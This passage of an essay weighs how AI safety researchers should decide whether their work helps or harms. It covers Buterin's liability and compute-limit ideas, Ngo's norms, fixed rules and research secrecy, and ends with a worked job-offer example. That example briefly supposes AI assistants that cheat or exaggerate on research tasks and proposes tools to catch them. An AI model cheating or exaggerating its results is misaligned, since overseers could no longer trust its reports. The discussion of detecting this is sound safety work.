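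Attackers may still have the advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that a virus can spread long before anyone has a cure, and that operators of critical infrastructure sometimes leave software unpatched for decades. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic because defences would have to work in every area where an attack could be catastrophic. If there were five such areas and defenders had a 90% chance of success in each, they would have only a 59% chance of succeeding in all five. Partial success would still save lives. Gitcoin, in an article on funding defensive technology, concedes that calling a technology defensive requires evidence.

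Buterin was more persuaded by another objection, that if AGI is only three years away, there isn't time to build all these defences, so people must also slow down the danger. He proposed making companies legally liable for harm. He would also consider holding the owners of hijacked equipment responsible, which would give hospitals and power companies a strong reason to secure their computers. If liability weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. One way would be to build industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies sign an approval every week.

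People can start the defensive projects alone, but they would need governments and chipmakers to introduce these controls. Buterin's approach therefore gives worried people something useful to do, but it doesn't make slowing AI down easier.

### Ngo's norms

Richard Ngo doubts that people can reliably judge whether their own work helps more than it harms. In *What just happened?*, he compares them to an investor who thinks the stock market is in a bubble but plans to buy now and sell before it bursts. The plan depends on what other investors do, and many of them have the same plan. Everyone who follows it makes the bubble bigger. Ngo proposes several norms that rely less on such judgements.

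One norm is to choose as if you were deciding for many people besides yourself, because others may copy you or reach the same conclusion by the same reasoning. Ngo also thinks underestimating your influence is worse than overestimating it. Someone who followed this norm would be much less likely to try to limit the damage by joining a lab they considered unethical, or to join a race because they trusted themselves to win it responsibly.

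Suppose each safety researcher who joins a lab speeds up AI enough to reduce safety by 3 units. The team's useful work adds 10 units multiplied by the square root of its size, because the first members do the most valuable tasks. One researcher produces a net gain of 7 units. A hundred researchers add 100 units but remove 300, for a net loss of 200. If a hundred people each decide as though they were the only one, they will all join and do a lot of harm together.

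The same numbers show the norm's main weakness. The best team has three members and a net gain of about 8, but if everyone in a similar position must choose the same way, the lab gets either a hundred researchers or none. They could agree that only three will join, but then each has to decide whether they are one of the three, which again leaves room for excuses. Ngo admits that the norm is blunt. He would rather people applied it too often than too rarely, even if they lose some opportunities.

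For more complicated decisions, Ngo wants people to state the beliefs their choice depends on. If a belief proves false, or they start relying on a different one, they should say so publicly. He wants individuals to do this because it's hard to hold anybody responsible for a group's statement. A researcher joining a lab might write that they expect the lab to spend a fifth of its computing power on safety within two years, and anyone could later ask whether it had.

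This norm works only if people choose beliefs that evidence could show to be wrong. A belief that the lab would have been worse without them is almost impossible to check. Ngo's own example is also hard to check. He says research is robustly valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and people with integrity do it, but his critics could argue for years about whether a project met either condition. An employer may also forbid staff to reveal the facts that would show their beliefs were wrong.

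Ngo's last norm is that people who want to improve the world must sometimes give up money, prestige or power. He doesn't count donations to charity as strong evidence of integrity. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, for example, became a major donor to effective altruism and then went to prison for fraud. Ngo is more impressed by people who criticise the powerful when few others will.

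Jan Kulveit objects that most people can't keep making such sacrifices, especially when restraint earns so little credit. He would prefer to change the incentives so that doing the right thing requires less sacrifice. Ngo replies that he mainly wants to influence a few people who could set an example, and that small groups can grow quickly. He also accepts that his advice deserves some suspicion, because he gives it after gaining money and prestige at OpenAI. Another commenter suggests that a community could start by taking credit away from people whose work does harm. That might be more practical than rewarding restraint, because a harmful project leaves more evidence than an abandoned one.

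### Fixed rules

A reader of Ngo's first retrospective post proposed simpler rules: tell the truth, don't hide your views for strategic reasons, don't speed up capabilities, and don't found companies that do. He wrote that you could ask a five-year-old about most of these decisions, and he thought the AI safety community's clever reasoning had done no better than these rules would have.

A prohibition can beat case-by-case judgement even if it sometimes rules out good actions. Suppose a person gets ten offers, of which eight would do one unit of harm and two would do one unit of good. Refusing them all gives a total of zero. If the person judges each offer correctly 75% of the time, they will on average accept two harmful offers and 1.5 good ones, for a net loss of half a unit. They would have to be right more than 80% of the time to do better than the prohibition. If only half the offers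 were harmful, being right more than 50% of the time would be enough. Prohibitions therefore make most sense when most of the available actions are bad, or when people tend to err towards accepting.

Clever plans can also take people far from common sense. *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*, an April Fools' post, jokingly argues that accelerationists should support safety rules now, because a disaster could turn the public against AI for decades. It also argues, in the same spirit, that campaigners for a pause should worry that safety work will prevent the small disasters that might lead to a pause. One commenter thought a clever scheme could still be the right choice, but that its supporters would rarely be able to prove it.

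It isn't obvious how far a prohibition should extend. Another reader asked whether people worried about AI should refuse to use ChatGPT, or dismiss superintelligence as hype to scare off investors. He thought they shouldn't, but wanted a principled way to draw the line. Honesty already rules out the second, but it is less clear whether paying for a chatbot counts as speeding up capabilities.

People can rationalise their choice of rule as well as their choice of action. For example, two people may both promise to be honest, but one means only that they won't lie, while the other means that they will volunteer every important fact. Someone who wants to join a lab can pick the version of the rule that allows it.

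The counter-reply is that a rule becomes hard to change once a community has formed around it. People who judge each case separately can always say that new evidence changed their minds, and nobody can tell whether their salary was the real reason. If they break a well-known rule, they have to explain themselves to their friends. This is a good argument for adopting rules before anybody has much to gain from breaking them, but it is less helpful now that many AI safety researchers work at frontier labs and would have a say in the rules. Organizations can also abandon written rules under pressure, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause less than two and a half years after making it.

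### Keeping results secret

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) followed a fixed rule of keeping its research secret by default, because it worried that its findings might help people build more capable AI. An advantage of this rule is that MIRI can later reverse a decision to keep a result secret, which it can't do with a decision to publish.

Sam Marks of Anthropic thinks secrecy "stymies scientific progress". Other researchers can't find errors in work they haven't seen, or build on it. Sandberg describes evidence from the United States, where the government can order inventors to keep a patent secret for national security. The orders kept inventions out of the public domain but also reduced later work on them, even after the government lifted the orders. Marks also objects when safety researchers avoid any question that sounds like capabilities research, because the two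 subjects overlap too much for them to do good science that way.

Marks judges his own work by asking whether he would be glad if every AI developer knew about it. If so, he probably isn't doing it just to help Anthropic win. MIRI had to answer a similar question before publishing, but if the answer was no, it could keep the result from everyone who was training frontier models. A lab that keeps a result secret can still use it to develop its own models faster, so secrecy mainly slows down its rivals.

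### A job offer

Suppose Hannah works at a small nonprofit, studying how to detect deception in AI models. A frontier lab offers her five times her salary to improve the AI assistants that run its experiments. The recruiter says that the assistants will do alignment research, and that if Hannah declines, the lab will hire an engineer who cares less about safety.

In this example with invented numbers, AGI is 50 months away, and the field of alignment will do 50 months' worth of work by then. If Hannah takes the job, the assistants will speed up capabilities research by 10% and alignment research by 6%. If the other engineer takes it, they will speed up capabilities research by 8% and alignment research by 3%. Hannah could also ask for a different post, building tools that catch the assistants when they cheat or exaggerate. This would speed up alignment research by 4%, and capabilities research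 by 2% because the lab could rely on the assistants more. A real researcher would know these numbers much less precisely.

| What happens | Months until AGI | Months' worth of alignment work by then |
|---|---|---|
| Hannah declines and nobody takes the job | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Hannah takes the job | 45.5 | 48.2 |
| Hannah declines and the other engineer takes it | 46.3 | 47.7 |
| Hannah builds the checking tools and nobody takes the job | 49.0 | 51.0 |
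| Hannah builds the checking tools and the other engineer takes the job | 45.4 | 48.6 |

If Hannah only considers accepting or declining, the result of Bostrom's test depends on whether the lab would fill the job without her. Taking the job is better than leaving it to the other engineer but worse than leaving it empty, so she should accept only if she is more than about 79% sure that the lab would fill it. The recruiter has a reason to exaggerate that probability, and the salary gives Hannah a reason to believe the recruiter.

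Ngo's norm of choosing for others makes declining look better. The lab may have dozens of similar jobs, and it could easily replace Hannah if only she declined. But if everyone who shared her worries declined, it might fill only 60% of the jobs, which is below the threshold. A prohibition on speeding up capabilities would also rule out the job, without any arithmetic, unless the community accepts the recruiter's description of it as alignment research. A rule against founding capabilities companies wouldn't apply to Hannah.

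The other norms would make it harder for her to fool herself, though they don't settle the choice. She could ask whether she would take the job at her present salary. Before accepting, she could get the lab's written permission to say why if she leaves, and publish the beliefs behind her decision, for example that the assistants will spend at least half their time on alignment. If she declines, she should write down her reasons too, since they could also prove wrong. Promising to keep her methods secret would help little, because the lab would still use them.

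If Hannah declines the job, she could keep studying deception, follow Buterin's approach and use existing AI models to repair old software in hospitals, or take a few months off to think. But leaving in a hurry can be another case of the politician's syllogism. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) recalls that when he began to doubt the wisdom of his AI work, he considered becoming an anti-AI activist and taking his book about neural networks offline. He decided that such steps were reflexive, because he hadn't yet investigated the underlying questions. Hannah can at least reverse a refusal more easily than an acceptance, since she can apply for a similar job next year but can't take back what she taught the lab.

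On these numbers, the checking tools are the best choice whether or not the lab fills the original job. Hannah would have missed them if she had considered only the job offer. Bostrom's test favours them, and so does Ngo's norm if there is enough useful checking for everyone like her to do. A strict prohibition would rule them out because they speed up capabilities research by 2%, and if Hannah obeyed it, the field would lose about a month's worth of alignment work.
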